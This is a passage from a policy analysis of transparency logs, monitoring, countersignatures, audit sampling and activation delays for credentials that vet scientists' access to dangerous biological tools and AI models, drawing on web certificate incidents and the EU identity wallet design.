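### The European identity wallet

The closest published design comes from the European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app in which people will keep proofs of their identity and qualifications. Banks, shops and public offices that want data from a wallet, called relying parties, must register. Each receives an access certificate that identifies it, and may also receive a registration certificate that lists the data it may request, much like a scope.

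*Certificate Transparency for Relying Party Certificates*, from Austria's Secure Information Technology Center (A-SIT), proposes a public log for both kinds of certificate. A-SIT calls the design Relying Party Certificate Transparency (RPCT). The service presents its certificates and the user's wallet checks them, so the service corresponds to a scientist and the wallet to a provider. The wallet would refuse any certificate that arrives without a valid log proof. Two familiar threats are that an authority might give an impostor an access certificate and that a registration certificate might allow a service to ask for more than it registered.

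RPCT keeps a chain of hashes for each service. Whenever the service's certificates change, the log computes a new link:

h₂ = Hash(T₂ ‖ v₂ ‖ h₁)

where T₂ is the time, v₂ is the set of certificates valid from then on, and h₁ is the previous link. Suppose a bank receives an access certificate at T₁ and a registration certificate at T₂. At T₃ the authority revokes the registration certificate, so v₃ contains only the access certificate. The log needs no separate revocation list. Anyone who follows the chain can see the registration certificate enter the set at T₂ and leave it at T₃.

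The newest link for each service goes into a Merkle tree arranged by service identifier, which A-SIT calls a Merkle Patricia trie. Because every identifier has a fixed place, the log can provide a short proof that a service has no entry, which an ordinary Certificate Transparency log cannot. But lookup helps only people who know which identifier to look for. A bank that looks up its own identifier will not find an impostor registered under a slightly different one. A-SIT suggests that identifiers could begin with a country code, which would let a national regulator read its own part of the tree. A researcher log could arrange its entries by sponsor institution in the same way, so that a university could retrieve every credential that lists it as sponsor.

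The wallet can check a proof without contacting the log. The service fetches the proof and gives it to the wallet, which checks it against a signed root it has already downloaded, so nobody at the log learns which services the person uses. A revoked service can't produce a proof that matches the newest root, but its old proof still matches an old root, so the wallet has to require a recent root. A-SIT suggests regular updates without setting a maximum age. Most researchers' providers are always online and could require a root only minutes old.

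In A-SIT's evaluation, finding one service among N requires reading all N entries in an ordinary log, while RPCT needs a number of hashes proportional to log N. Reading a service's full history requires following one link per update. These results follow from the data structure, and A-SIT reports no timings or trials with real wallets. The peer-reviewed paper on the design, *Guardians of the Registry* (Fasllija and More, 2025), says that the architecture could serve any user-centred credential system. That seems plausible for the hashing but less so for the contents, since a scientist may have good reasons to object to a public list of her projects, while a bank can hardly object to one of the data it requests.

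### What EU law requires

ETSI describes Certificate Transparency as mandatory for access certificates, but the regulation it cites is less strict. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025) applies from December 24, 2026. Its Annex IV requires an issuer's policy documents to include "a description, where relevant," of how the issuer logs all its access certificates under RFC 9162, the second version of the protocol. An issuer could argue that logging is not relevant to it and describe nothing. Annex V asks for a similar description for registration certificates but does not name a standard. The regulation also does not require wallets to refuse unlogged certificates, which is the rule that enforces logging on the web.

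The design also requires national registers to answer anyone's query with a service's current and past certificates. They sign each answer, which shows where it came from but not whether it is complete. Issuers must publish a revocation within 24 hours of a request from an entitled party. These parties include the service itself, supervisory bodies and data protection authorities. A researcher scheme would need a similar list of who can request revocation, presumably including the sponsor institution.

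The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (February 2026) would add the histories from transparency logs to the registers' answers, again "where relevant". It would also have an intermediary's access certificate name the service the intermediary acts for, much as a student's token points to the virologist's credential.

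### Diplomas with a visible history

Universities have a related problem with false degrees. Under the BlockCerts standard, they publish a hash of each diploma on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Saramago, Jehl and colleagues (2021), in *A Tree-based Construction for Verifiable Diplomas with Issuer Transparency*, object that a single authorised signature is still enough to create a diploma. If the signing key leaks or its holder takes a bribe, a false degree can be added to the blockchain and will remain there.

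Their alternative records the steps that lead to the diploma. The staff who grade a course certify the result when they grade it, and small programs on the ledger, called notaries, enforce rules such as a minimum of two signatures. The diploma combines these records. To invent a graduate, a forger would have to corrupt staff at many steps and could not backdate the results, because the ledger fixes the time of each one.

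Vetting takes only days or weeks, so it cannot leave such a long trail, but another organisation could sign one of its steps. If the university confirmed the virologist's post with its own key, and the log rejected any entry without that signature, a thief would need keys from two organisations. This would prevent some forgeries, whereas a log alone only makes them visible. It would also require every sponsor institution to look after a signing key, which could be a burden for a small laboratory.

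The log does not need a blockchain. Saramago and colleagues found that a public blockchain was expensive and had limited capacity. They also tried a private ledger that periodically records a fingerprint on a public blockchain. Witnesses who countersign tree heads could provide similar protection against rewriting.

### A log of designs is a different record

In June 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published a similar-sounding proposal, *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026). Under this proposal, design tools would keep a tamper-evident record of how each biological sequence came about. A DNA-synthesis company or regulator who receives a sequence often cannot tell whether its designer had a safe purpose. The record would accompany the design from tool to tool. Each record would carry a signature from a key held in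 hardware, hashes would chain the records together, and an append-only log would make later changes visible. Berke and colleagues consider these techniques mature and think the main obstacles are in governance.

Their log would record designs, not credentials. If an impostor obtained a credential in the virologist's name and used it to design a protein, the design record could be technically accurate but still attribute the work to her. A log of issued credentials would show the false credential, perhaps before the impostor had designed anything, but it would not record the protein. The two logs could work together if each design record cited the log entry for the credential used.

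### A very small log

A shared vetting body might issue, for illustration, 5,000 credentials a year, or about 14 a day. The web's logs receive millions of certificates a day. Even at one million a day, they would receive 5,000 about every seven minutes.

If renewals, changes and revocations doubled the number of entries to 10,000 a year, the log would grow by 50 megabytes a year, assuming a generous 5 kilobytes per entry. By comparison, SSLMate stores 51 terabytes to monitor websites. After ten years the log would have 100,000 entries, and an inclusion proof would need at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

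A log this small does not need much of the engineering in newer logs. RPCT arranges its tree by identifier partly so that monitors don't have to read everything, but a university could download the whole researcher log in seconds and search it on a laptop. A provider could also keep a full copy and, by updating it, learn of new revocations without asking the vetting body about a particular scientist.

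Researcher credentials would still need a second log, even though the volume is small. If the only log had to close because of a faulty entry, as IPng's log did, the vetting body could not issue a usable credential or record a revocation until somebody built a replacement and every provider agreed to accept it.

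## Which rogue credentials would the log reveal, and to whom?

Certificate logs work because a domain's owner knows which certificates it requested, so it can spot a rogue one without judging whether it looks reasonable. On September 14, 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. Google's staff found it in the public logs, as Somogyi and Eijdenberg reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015).

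Software can enforce logging but cannot determine which entries are true. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) points out that the owner of each name has to recognise every certificate published for it, and the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* leaves detection to domain owners and other interested parties.

The knowledge needed to recognize a rogue researcher credential is divided between the scientist, her institution and the vetting body. For some rogue credentials, perhaps only the vetting body has it. No one has tested this on a real researcher log, so the evidence comes from website certificates and one digital-identity design, and the rest is reasoning.

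| What is wrong with the credential | Who outside the vetting body could tell | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor holds it in a real scientist's name | The scientist, and perhaps her university | Neither of them reads the log |
| It names an invented employee of a real institution | The institution | Its staff records are incomplete |
| It names an invented institution | Probably nobody | No real organisation has a reason to look |
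| It gives a real scientist too wide a scope | Perhaps her biosafety officer | The right scope is a matter of judgement |
| Somebody forged it with a stolen key | Depends on the name and scope in it | The forged entry looks like any other |

### What scientists and universities would recognise

The impersonated virologist is in much the same position as Google, but she has to find the entry first. Searching by name is unreliable because scientists share names and clerks misspell them. *CA/Symantec Issues*, Mozilla's record of Symantec's failures, lists typing errors among the faults in certificates from CrossCert, a Korean company that approved certificates on Symantec's behalf. A domain owner searching for the correct spelling would not have found those certificates. An ORCID number would help the virologist only if the entry contained the right one.

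A university can recognise an invented person listed as one of its own postdocs if someone compares the log with the staff list. This would not take much work. If 400 institutions sponsored the 5,000 credentials in the earlier example, each would have on average 12 or 13 new entries a year to check.

However, staff lists may omit visiting scholars, people with joint appointments and recent hires. If research offices queried only 2% of the honest credentials, they would raise 100 false alarms a year. With five rogue credentials in the log, that is at least 20 false alarms for every real one. An office that has investigated a dozen harmless discrepancies may well stop checking.

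An unjustified scope is harder to recognise. The virologist knows what she asked for, but if a reviewer gave her more by mistake, she may never notice, because the extra permission doesn't get in her way. If she paid for it, she will keep quiet. Her biosafety officer knows the project and might see that the scope is too broad. But two honest reviewers could disagree about the range of viruses a vaccine project needs to cover, whereas control of a domain is a matter of fact.

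Outsiders could still notice an odd entry. If 40 credentials for influenza vaccine work cover influenza alone and one covers every class of pathogen, any reader of the log can ask why. Similar searches for odd web certificates have been productive, though they usually yield only a suspicion. An outside researcher who found questionable Symantec certificates for example.com asked ICANN, which owns the name, whether it had authorised them. According to the report on Mozilla's bug tracker, it had not. A credential naming an invented institution could not be checked this way, because there would be no real owner to ask.

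### Entries that name nobody real

Symantec's test certificates are the closest comparison on the web. After the google.com discovery, the company reported that its staff had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

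No domain owner could have objected to those 2,458 certificates. At the time, Chrome required receipts only for "extended validation" certificates, but Sleevi thought that logging more of Symantec's certificates might have exposed the problem sooner. That seems right, because anyone can look up a domain and see that it has no owner. Scientists have no comparable register. Public lists of researchers and laboratories are incomplete, so a missing name proves little, especially for a new company or a small institute in a poorer country.

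*Credential Issuance Transparency* (2025), a peer-reviewed design for a log of digital identity credentials, has the same limit. Each user has a secret identifier, known only to the user and the issuer, and tests every log entry against it to find false ones. The design counts an issuance as wrongful only if the issuer gives one person's identity to somebody else. It deliberately excludes false attributes, such as a wrong age, so it would also exclude a researcher credential with an unjustified scope.

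*Credential Issuance Transparency* concedes that an issuer could build a credential on an identifier that belongs to nobody, give it to an accomplice and record it faithfully in the log. No user's test would match the entry, so no user would be alerted. The paper raises this case for services that check an attribute and ignore the holder's pseudonym, and it admits that such an abuse is "hard to capture in a rigorous definition". A provider of restricted tools is often in the same position, because it has no earlier account to compare with a new customer's pseudonym and decides mostly on the scope.

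An invented institution would have to appear in the log as a new name, so an index by institution would greatly narrow the search for it, though the index alone would not identify it. If 50 new sponsors joined each year, an overseer could investigate all of them at about one a week, which is far less work than investigating 5,000 people.

The overseer would need evidence that did not come from the newcomer or the vetting body. Feldman and colleagues describe one possible source, the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires organisations that handle certain dangerous biological agents to register and designate responsible officials. Registration would be good evidence that a laboratory exists, but a missing registration would mean very little because many legitimate biologists never work with those agents.

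A well-funded front with a real laboratory might pass this investigation too. Feldman and colleagues are somewhat reassured by banking, which has ways to detect well-resourced actors behind complicated ownership structures. But that work requires access to company records, and a log could do little more than show investigators which companies to examine.

### A countersignature from the sponsor institution

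Universities don't have to read the log, and busy ones will sometimes neglect it. If a countersignature were compulsory, providers would refuse any credential that the sponsor institution had not also signed, so the university would have to respond before the credential could work. The countersignature would mainly let a provider's software check the institutional endorsement that Feldman and colleagues propose.

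The university's signature would have to cover the scientist's name, the key on her device, the scope and the dates. If the university signed only a statement that it employs her, the vetting body could attach that statement to somebody else's key or to a much wider scope. A personnel office can confirm the post, while a biosafety officer is better placed to confirm the project. Asking both to sign gives more protection, but in a small institute one person may do both jobs, and that person may also be the applicant.

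Providers also need to know which signing key belongs to which university. If the vetting body keeps that list, an intruder there could add a false key under a real university's name, and the countersignature would then prove nothing. Putting the keys in the log would let each university watch for changes to its own. These changes would be rare, so an unexpected one would be easy to spot.

With those precautions, countersignatures should stop most impostors and invented employees of real institutions. They would not stop fraud by an invented institution, which would sign for its own staff, or by a corrupt official at a real one.

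Some of the burden would fall on honest people. Somebody at every institution would have to look after the key and answer requests promptly, even during the summer holidays. Independent researchers would need a sponsor. Feldman and colleagues suggest that an institution's refusal to sponsor an outsider is a useful sign of risk. It seems a weak sign, since a university's lawyers may refuse simply because the university gains nothing from accepting the liability.

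### Matching the log with the case files

The vetting body, unlike outsiders, knows the evidence and the decision in each case. An overseer could compare its case files with the log. Every entry should match one approved file with the same holder, key and scope, and every approved file should have one entry.

This comparison is the best check against a stolen key, because a forged entry will have no matching file, even if it uses a plausible name that no scientist or university is looking for. It would also catch an employee who widened a scope after the reviewer approved a narrower one. If reviewers record their decisions in a fixed format, a computer can check 5,000 of them against the log in seconds. The vetting body could run the comparison every night. The overseer should repeat it independently, because a corrupt employee might suppress the vetting body's warnings.

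A file can match its hash in the log and still be false. A bribed reviewer could write a tidy account of a telephone call that never happened. An honest file can also be too incomplete to rely on. For some certificates, CrossCert kept such poor records of its telephone checks that nobody could confirm it had done them properly. Symantec committed to re-checking all of CrossCert's certificates, more than 10,000. For the more than 20,000 issued by its other partners, Symantec searched the partners' own activity logs for faults, though Mozilla thought those logs might be suspect.

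CrossCert's employees had also overridden warnings in Symantec's issuing software, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. A vetting body should therefore record in its files every exception a reviewer makes and the reason for it. An overseer short of time could read the files with exceptions first.

### Re-vetting a random sample

To find a false file, somebody has to check the facts again. The overseer could choose credentials at random and repeat the vetting, using contact details it found itself. The log fixes the list from which the overseer draws the sample. Otherwise, a corrupt vetting body could leave rogue credentials off the list. The overseer should draw the sample only after the entries are logged, so that nobody at the vetting body can predict which files it will ask for.

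If the overseer re-checks a fraction f of the credentials, r of them are rogue, and each re-check of a rogue credential has a probability q of exposing the fault, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − fq)^r

If 5 of 5,000 credentials are rogue, and we assume for now that a re-check always exposes the fault (q = 1), then re-checking 10% of the credentials gives a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of finding at least one rogue credential. To raise that chance to 95%, the overseer must re-check about 45%.

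| Share re-checked | Credentials re-checked | Chance of finding at least one if every re-check works | Chance if half of them work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 150 | 14% | 7% |
| 10% | 500 | 41% | 23% |
| 45% | 2,250 | 95% | 72% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 100% | 97% |

The 3% row corresponds to an existing rule for certificate authorities. Sheehy (2013), in *Clarification*, quotes the industry's requirement that each authority audit itself at least quarterly, on a random sample of at least the greater of one certificate or 3% of its certificates. Markham (2017), in *Changing numbers of self-audited certificates*, proposed a minimum of five because auditing a single certificate makes problems too easy to overlook when volumes are small. A researcher scheme would issue credentials in small volumes, and even 150 re-checks a year would probably miss all five rogue credentials.

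Larger samples soon take a lot of investigators' time. If a thorough re-check takes three hours, 500 would occupy one investigator for most of a year, and 2,250 would need about four investigators. Scientists would also have to answer the same questions again, some only weeks after their first review.

The overseer can do better by concentrating on the credentials that could cause the most harm. If all five rogue credentials were among the 1,000 with the widest scope, re-checking 450 of those would give the same 95% chance with fewer re-checks than the 10% sample. The overseer should still re-check some of the others, or a corrupt reviewer would learn which credentials nobody examines.

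The figures in the last column matter because re-checking helps only if it would expose the fault. A second reviewer who reads the same forged documents may make the same mistake. A telephone call to the real virologist would expose an impostor almost every time, so q is close to 1 for that fault. For a front institution that satisfies every written rule, q may be close to zero, in which case even re-checking all 5,000 credentials would be unlikely to expose it. For an unjustified scope, the second reviewer should see the application without the first decision, because people tend to defer to a colleague's earlier judgement.

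An overseer's independence matters as much as the size of its sample. Symantec supervised its partners mainly through outside audits. Mozilla found that one partner, CrossCert, had narrowed its audit to save money, leaving out some of what it could issue, and that Symantec had not noticed until it investigated in early 2017. An overseer could fail in the same way if its sample, budget or questions depend on the vetting body.

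### Deterrence and later investigation

Supporters of a log can reply that it is useful even when nobody recognises a rogue entry at the time, because a corrupt issuer still has to leave permanent, signed evidence. Educated Guesswork makes a similar case for certificate logs, though it criticises their design. Many of certificate authorities' faults are simple mistakes that third parties can find once the certificates are public, and the public record has helped get several authorities removed from browsers.

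How much this deters a corrupt employee depends on how many rogue credentials he issues. If the overseer re-checks 10% of credentials at random and always catches the rogue ones among them, an employee who issues one has a 90% chance of escaping that round. His chance falls to 59% if he issues five, and to 12% if he issues 20. The log and the sampling would be a serious threat to somebody who sells credentials regularly, but much less of a threat to an employee who sells one for a large sum. A single credential may be enough to cause great harm if it gives access to the most dangerous tools.

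People can also check the entry later, which should worry an employee who expects to stay in the profession. It would worry an intruder much less, because if a thief uses a stolen key from abroad, the entry shows that the key signed something but doesn't identify him.

The log is probably more useful for investigating rogue credentials than for deterring them. When one rogue credential is discovered, investigators first need to find the others. Symantec struggled to do this with its test certificates, and published several versions of its "final" report as the number grew. A complete log would at least give investigators a full list to start from. They could pick out every credential with the same sponsor institution or the same unusual scope, and warn the providers before working out exactly what went wrong.

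Investigators would also want to know who approved each credential. According to Mozilla, Symantec's partners issued certificates that did not show which company had approved them. A researcher log could avoid this by giving each reviewer a code and including it in the entry for every credential they approve. Investigators who found one corrupt decision could then look up the reviewer's other cases.

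Evidence deters an institution only if someone is prepared to act on it. Symantec dismissed three employees over the test certificates, but browsers continued to trust the company's certificates for years. After further failures by Symantec, browser makers agreed to withdraw that trust in stages. Mozilla scheduled the removal of Symantec's root certificates from Firefox for October 2018, three years after Google found the false certificate in the logs.

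## Would a rogue credential be detected in time?

A scientist who finds a rogue credential in her name can stop its holder only if she acts before he has what he wanted. Much depends on the credential's exposure time, the period from its issue until every provider refuses it. Exposure time has four parts:

E = P + L + J + S

P is the publication delay, from when the credential is signed to when it appears in the log. L is the wait until a monitor looks at the new entry. J is the time people take to judge whether the alarm is real. S is the time until the last provider stops accepting the credential.

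There is no researcher log to measure, so the evidence has to come from websites, where P is usually small. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that almost all logs published new certificates within a few minutes and that most of the delay came from the monitors. When nobody is monitoring, L can last for months.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices use Cloudflare's free service at the IP address 1.1.1.1 to translate website names into numerical addresses. From February 2024 to August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists when Fina issued and revoked each one. Fina said it had made them for internal tests and had made an error when entering the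 IP addresses.

Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 33 minutes, one of them after 59 seconds. Four more lasted 19 to 42 days. The remaining three were still valid when someone raised the matter publicly on the discussion site Hacker News on September 1, 2025. The oldest of these dated from May 24.

Cloudflare was slow to react even then. Staff misjudged a report sent to its vulnerability disclosure programme on September 2, then misjudged another early the next morning. Later on September 3, the right team picked up a report on a public mailing list, where *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed the three certificates that were still valid. Within about 80 minutes, the team had declared an incident and written to Fina and Microsoft. Fina revoked the certificates the following morning, about 19 hours after the team picked up the report.

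For the certificate of May 24, the 102 days divide as follows (times in UTC).

| Stage | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody raises it in public | May 24, 22:56 | September 1, 05:23 | 99 days |
| Cloudflare's team has not yet taken it up | September 1, 05:23 | September 3, 10:59 | 2 days 6 hours |
| Fina has not yet revoked it | September 3, 10:59 | September 4, 06:13 | 19 hours |

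Cloudflare operates certificate logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to new certificates, yet it missed all twelve. It gives three reasons. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It had too little filtering, and its staff could not manually review the huge number of certificates issued for its many names. The alerts were also so noisy that it had not turned them on for all its domains.

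Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. An attacker would have needed the private key, a victim whose software accepted Fina's certificates, and control of the traffic between that victim and 1.1.1.1. Microsoft's software accepted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not. Fina said it had kept the keys to itself and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one" because most software that uses such services doesn't demand logging receipts, and Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs.

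Microsoft blocked the certificates almost nine hours before Fina revoked them. In Fina's preliminary report, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic says that Fina heard of the problem from Microsoft, although Cloudflare had also written to Fina directly twice. A provider of restricted biological tools should likewise be able to block a credential on a credible warning, without waiting for the vetting body to respond.

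### Slower and quicker alarms

Late discovery harmed users of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service with servers in Germany. From April 18, 2023, somebody obtained certificates for the service from Let's Encrypt and used them to intercept users' connections. In *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode*, ValdikSS (2023) confirms 90 days of interception, from July to October, and thinks it may have begun in April. He suspects, without confirmation, that the hosting companies were complying with a request from the German police.

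The rogue certificates were in the public logs, but nobody was watching for them. On October 16 an administrator was puzzled by an error message about an expired certificate, because all the certificates on his server were current. The interceptors had failed to renew one of theirs. A search of the logs then found the others, the earliest of which was 181 days old.

Google did much better in 2015, when it announced the discovery of Symantec's google.com precertificate four days after Symantec issued it. But the precertificate was valid for only one day, as Somogyi and Eijdenberg note, so it had already expired. Finding Symantec's other test certificates took far longer. According to Mozilla, Symantec had been issuing them since April 2009 and did not announce the results of its second audit until October 12, four weeks after the google.com incident.

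The quickest of these alarms turned out to be false. The Hacker News (2016) reported that Facebook's own monitor had flagged unexpected certificates for parts of fb.com within an hour. Facebook's security engineers investigated for some hours and had the certificates revoked before anyone used them. They learned that a company hosting some of Facebook's pages had requested the certificates with the approval of another Facebook team, which had not told the security engineers.

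Universities will have the same trouble with visiting scholars and recent hires, and may be tempted to filter the alerts. Mozilla staff once counted 214 trusted certificates for Firefox and Mozilla domains, all but seven of them from DigiCert, and one staff member suggested not monitoring DigiCert at all. That would have removed nearly all the noise, but the monitoring would also have missed any false certificate from DigiCert. A university couldn't use this filter on researcher credentials because they would all come from the same vetting body.

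### Monitors that miss entries

Most domain owners rely on somebody else's monitor. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, tested five such services in October 2018. They pooled the certificates that the five returned for the thousand most popular websites and found that each service had missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of them. In a smaller test with 102 certificates for domains that the researchers controlled, four services found every certificate within eight hours, while Facebook's took more than four weeks.

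The larger figures are probably too pessimistic. Kimura (2023) asked in *Reliability of Monitors* what could be done about the gaps, and Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, replied that the researchers had misused his service. He wrote that they had read only the first of several pages of results and had counted certificates that browsers would have rejected anyway. He said they could not show him one properly logged certificate that was really missing. Ayer was defending his own product, but his objections are specific and he offered to publish the correspondence.

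Sun and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, ran a more careful test for 52 days in early 2020. They queried six services daily about roughly 4,000 domains and separated certificates that arrived late from those that never arrived. SSLMate's and Google's services returned almost all the late certificates within two days, Facebook's within four, crt.sh's within six and Censys's within 15. Entrust's was much slower and returned some only after 51 days. These measurements are more than six years old, and Google's service has since closed, so they are weak evidence of how any one monitor performs today.

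A researcher log would be too small to overwhelm a monitor, but matching names would still be difficult. Sun and colleagues found that Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so an attacker could have hidden a certificate from it by writing the domain name in mixed case. Scientists' names can also vary in accents, initials and transliteration.

A university that hires a monitor also needs a way to check that it works. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses a design in which receipts provide evidence when a hired monitor fails to raise an alarm. Whoever hired the monitor can then check it at random, or use several monitors to check one another. In a researcher credential system, an overseer could also run drills. The vetting body would log a false credential for an invented postdoc at a university, and the overseer would measure how long the university takes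 to object.

### One credential, hour by hour

Suppose a corrupt employee of the vetting body issues a credential in our virologist's name, tied to an impostor's phone, at 10:00 on a Monday. Her university searches the log every morning at 9:00. Providers fetch a new status list every five minutes, the maximum age that Chew's prototype allows. The times below for human steps are guesses that assume the research office does its job well.

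| Event | Time | Since issue |
|---|---|---|
| The employee issues the credential and the log publishes it | Monday 10:00 | 0 |
| The university's search flags it | Tuesday 09:00 | 23 h |
| The research office reads the alert and asks the virologist | Tuesday 11:00 | 25 h |
| She answers that she never applied | Tuesday 15:00 | 29 h |
| The vetting body suspends the credential | Tuesday 16:30 | 30 h 30 min |
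| Every provider has the new status list | Tuesday 16:35 | 30 h 35 min |

The wait for the daily search accounts for 23 of the hours, and the status list for only five minutes. Searching the log every hour would therefore bring the alert forward by 22 hours, while refreshing the list every minute would make almost no difference. An hourly search of a log this size would take very little computing.

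But if the employee issues the credential on a Friday morning, the daily search flags it on Saturday and the office reads the alert on Monday, which gives the impostor 78 hours and 35 minutes. The employee could defeat the hourly search too by waiting until Friday evening, when nobody would be at work to read the alert. All this assumes that the university checks at all. If it monitors its credentials as jabber.ru monitored its certificates, the exposure time could be six months.

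The vetting body can save time by suspending a credential as soon as the virologist or her university objects, and investigating afterwards. The European wallet rules allow 24 hours for a revocation, which in this example could let the impostor continue until Wednesday afternoon. A malicious complaint could lock an honest scientist out for a day, but this is less serious because the vetting body can quickly restore her access, while it cannot take back what an impostor has learned.

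Providers have to act on the list as well as fetch it. If an AI company checks the credential only when the user logs in, a session that starts in the morning may run into the night without another check. A DNA-synthesis company that checks the credential when it takes an order should check it again before shipping.

### How long does the holder need?

No study appears to have measured how long someone with a rogue credential would take to obtain something dangerous. The estimates below are rough and based only on how each kind of service works.

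| Kind of access | Time until revocation comes too late | What a late revocation still stops |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to an AI model | Minutes | Further answers |
| A design tool on the provider's computers | Minutes to hours | Further designs |
| A download of the whole model | The length of the download | Nothing |
| A benchtop DNA synthesiser | Perhaps hours | Later runs |
| A DNA order from a company | Probably days, until the parcel leaves | The delivery, if the company checks again |

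Thirty hours is too long for most of these. The table may still overstate the risk, because someone who gets a dangerous answer has more work to do before they have a weapon. Someone with little laboratory experience might need the model's help every day for months as experiments failed, so cutting off their access on the second day would remove most of that help. But a skilled biologist who lacked a single detail could get it in an afternoon.

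The time a holder needs could therefore be anything from a few minutes to many months, and the vetting body can't tell which kind of holder it has. For scopes that could cause mass casualties, planning for minutes seems prudent, but no monitor run by people is that fast. Hicks (2023) observes in *SoK*, a survey of transparency technologies, that transmitting information about a bad outcome does not prevent it. To prevent the harm, somebody has to see the entry before the credential works.

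### An activation delay

An activation delay is a fixed wait between when a credential is logged and when providers will start to accept it. Suppose the delay in the example above is five days. The employee still issues the credential on Monday at 10:00, but no provider will accept it before Saturday at 10:00. The vetting body suspends it on Tuesday afternoon, so the impostor never uses it.

If the delay is D and the holder then needs a time H to do something irreversible, the alarm comes in time whenever

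E < D + H

With no delay, the outcome depends on H, which nobody knows, but H no longer matters once D is longer than E. The delay therefore has to be longer than E even in a bad week. A delay of three days (72 hours) would have been too short for the credential issued on Friday morning, which took more than 78 hours to stop. Five days would have left a margin of about 41 hours. A vetting body might reasonably count only working days, since universities close for more than a week around Christmas.

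The provider has to enforce the delay. If its software relied on a start date inside the credential, a thief with the signing key could backdate it. A safer check is to require an inclusion proof against a tree head that witnesses countersigned at least five days earlier, because the thief cannot add a new credential to that older tree. The software should also check the current status list, since an old tree head does not show later suspensions.

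The delay helps only if someone checks the log during it. It would not have helped jabber.ru, where the certificates sat in the logs for six months, or Cloudflare, where the oldest certificate still valid went unnoticed for 99 days. A researcher scheme should therefore notify the scientist and the sponsor institution as soon as each new credential is logged.

Software that reads the public log can send the notices. The vetting body shouldn't send them, because a corrupt employee could suppress them and a thief who makes credentials on his own computer would never trigger them. In the impersonation case, the vetting body's file contains the impostor's email address, so a notice sent there would reach only him. The university would have to forward the notice using its own staff directory.

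For illustration, suppose a scientist has an 80% chance of reading a notice and objecting within five days, and a research office has a 60% chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them stops an impersonation is

1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.6) = 0.92

or 92%. For an invented postdoc there is no scientist to object, and the figure falls to 60%. For an invented institution it is zero, since the notice goes to the people who committed the fraud. If a scientist has paid for a wider scope, only her biosafety officer is likely to object. The real chances may be lower, partly because the scientist and the office are likely to be on holiday at the same time. An overseer's investigation of new institutions can use the same five days, but only if it starts at once.

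Changes that widen a credential's scope need the same delay. Otherwise, a corrupt employee could issue a harmless credential, wait five days, and then extend it to every class of pathogen. Replacement keys should also wait, although this will inconvenience honest scientists who break their phones. Renewals with the same key and scope, revocations, and changes that narrow the scope can take effect immediately.

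The delay also makes the overseer's drills safe. A false credential that the vetting body revokes on the fourth day has never opened anything.

### Urgent outbreak work

A five-day wait could do harm in an outbreak. Suppose a laboratory that normally studies measles wants to help characterise a new respiratory virus, and its scientists need access to a protein-design tool. If cases double every three days, they will more than triple during the wait. The delay wouldn't necessarily cause those cases, since one laboratory's access to one tool seldom holds up the response, but the rule would be hard to defend to the scientists concerned.

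Most of the wait is avoidable. Scientists who already hold a suitable credential are unaffected, so public-health laboratories and vaccine groups could obtain theirs in advance. For everybody else, the delay could overlap with vetting. The vetting body would log the application on the day it arrived, with the applicant's key and requested scope, and send out the notices then. If the review took a week, the credential would work as soon as the reviewer approved it. Providers would have to check that the credential matched an application at least five days old. If a corrupt employee widened the scope after the application, the five-day wait would restart. One drawback is that the log would also contain applications the vetting body later refused, which some applicants would prefer to keep private.

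Some cases would still need an exception. The vetting body could waive the delay if an official at the sponsor institution and an overseer both confirmed the request by telephone, using numbers that did not come from the applicant. The credential might last 14 days and carry a mark showing the waiver, so providers could watch its use more closely.

Any fraudster would ask for the waiver, and an outbreak would give him both an excuse and a hurried reviewer, so the waiver has to remain rare. If 2% of 5,000 credentials used it, the overseer would have about two a week to confirm, which is manageable. In a pandemic there might be hundreds a week. The overseer would then need more staff or the authority to refuse waivers, and governments are unlikely to let it refuse them for long.

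### Narrow first scopes and short validity

The delay could apply only to the riskier things the virologist wants to do. On the first day, her credential could allow low-risk work, such as asking an AI model about published influenza research. More dangerous permissions would start after five days. Downloading a high-risk model, which revocation can't undo, might require a month without objections and a countersignature from her university. Carter and Butchello's four risk levels would suit these stages because they already separate API use from possession of the full model.

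Staging makes the delay much easier for honest scientists to accept, limits what an impostor who gets through can do at first, and gives the university several notices to react to. It does little against a patient adversary, because a state that has built a front laboratory can easily wait another month while its staff behave impeccably.

A short validity period limits the damage from a rogue credential that nobody notices. The maximum for website certificates has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Fina's certificates were valid for a year. Under a 47-day limit, the one issued on May 24 would have expired on July 10, eight weeks before Fina revoked it, without any action by Cloudflare. At jabber.ru, the 90-day limit on Let's Encrypt's certificates forced the interceptors to keep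 renewing, and a missed renewal exposed them.

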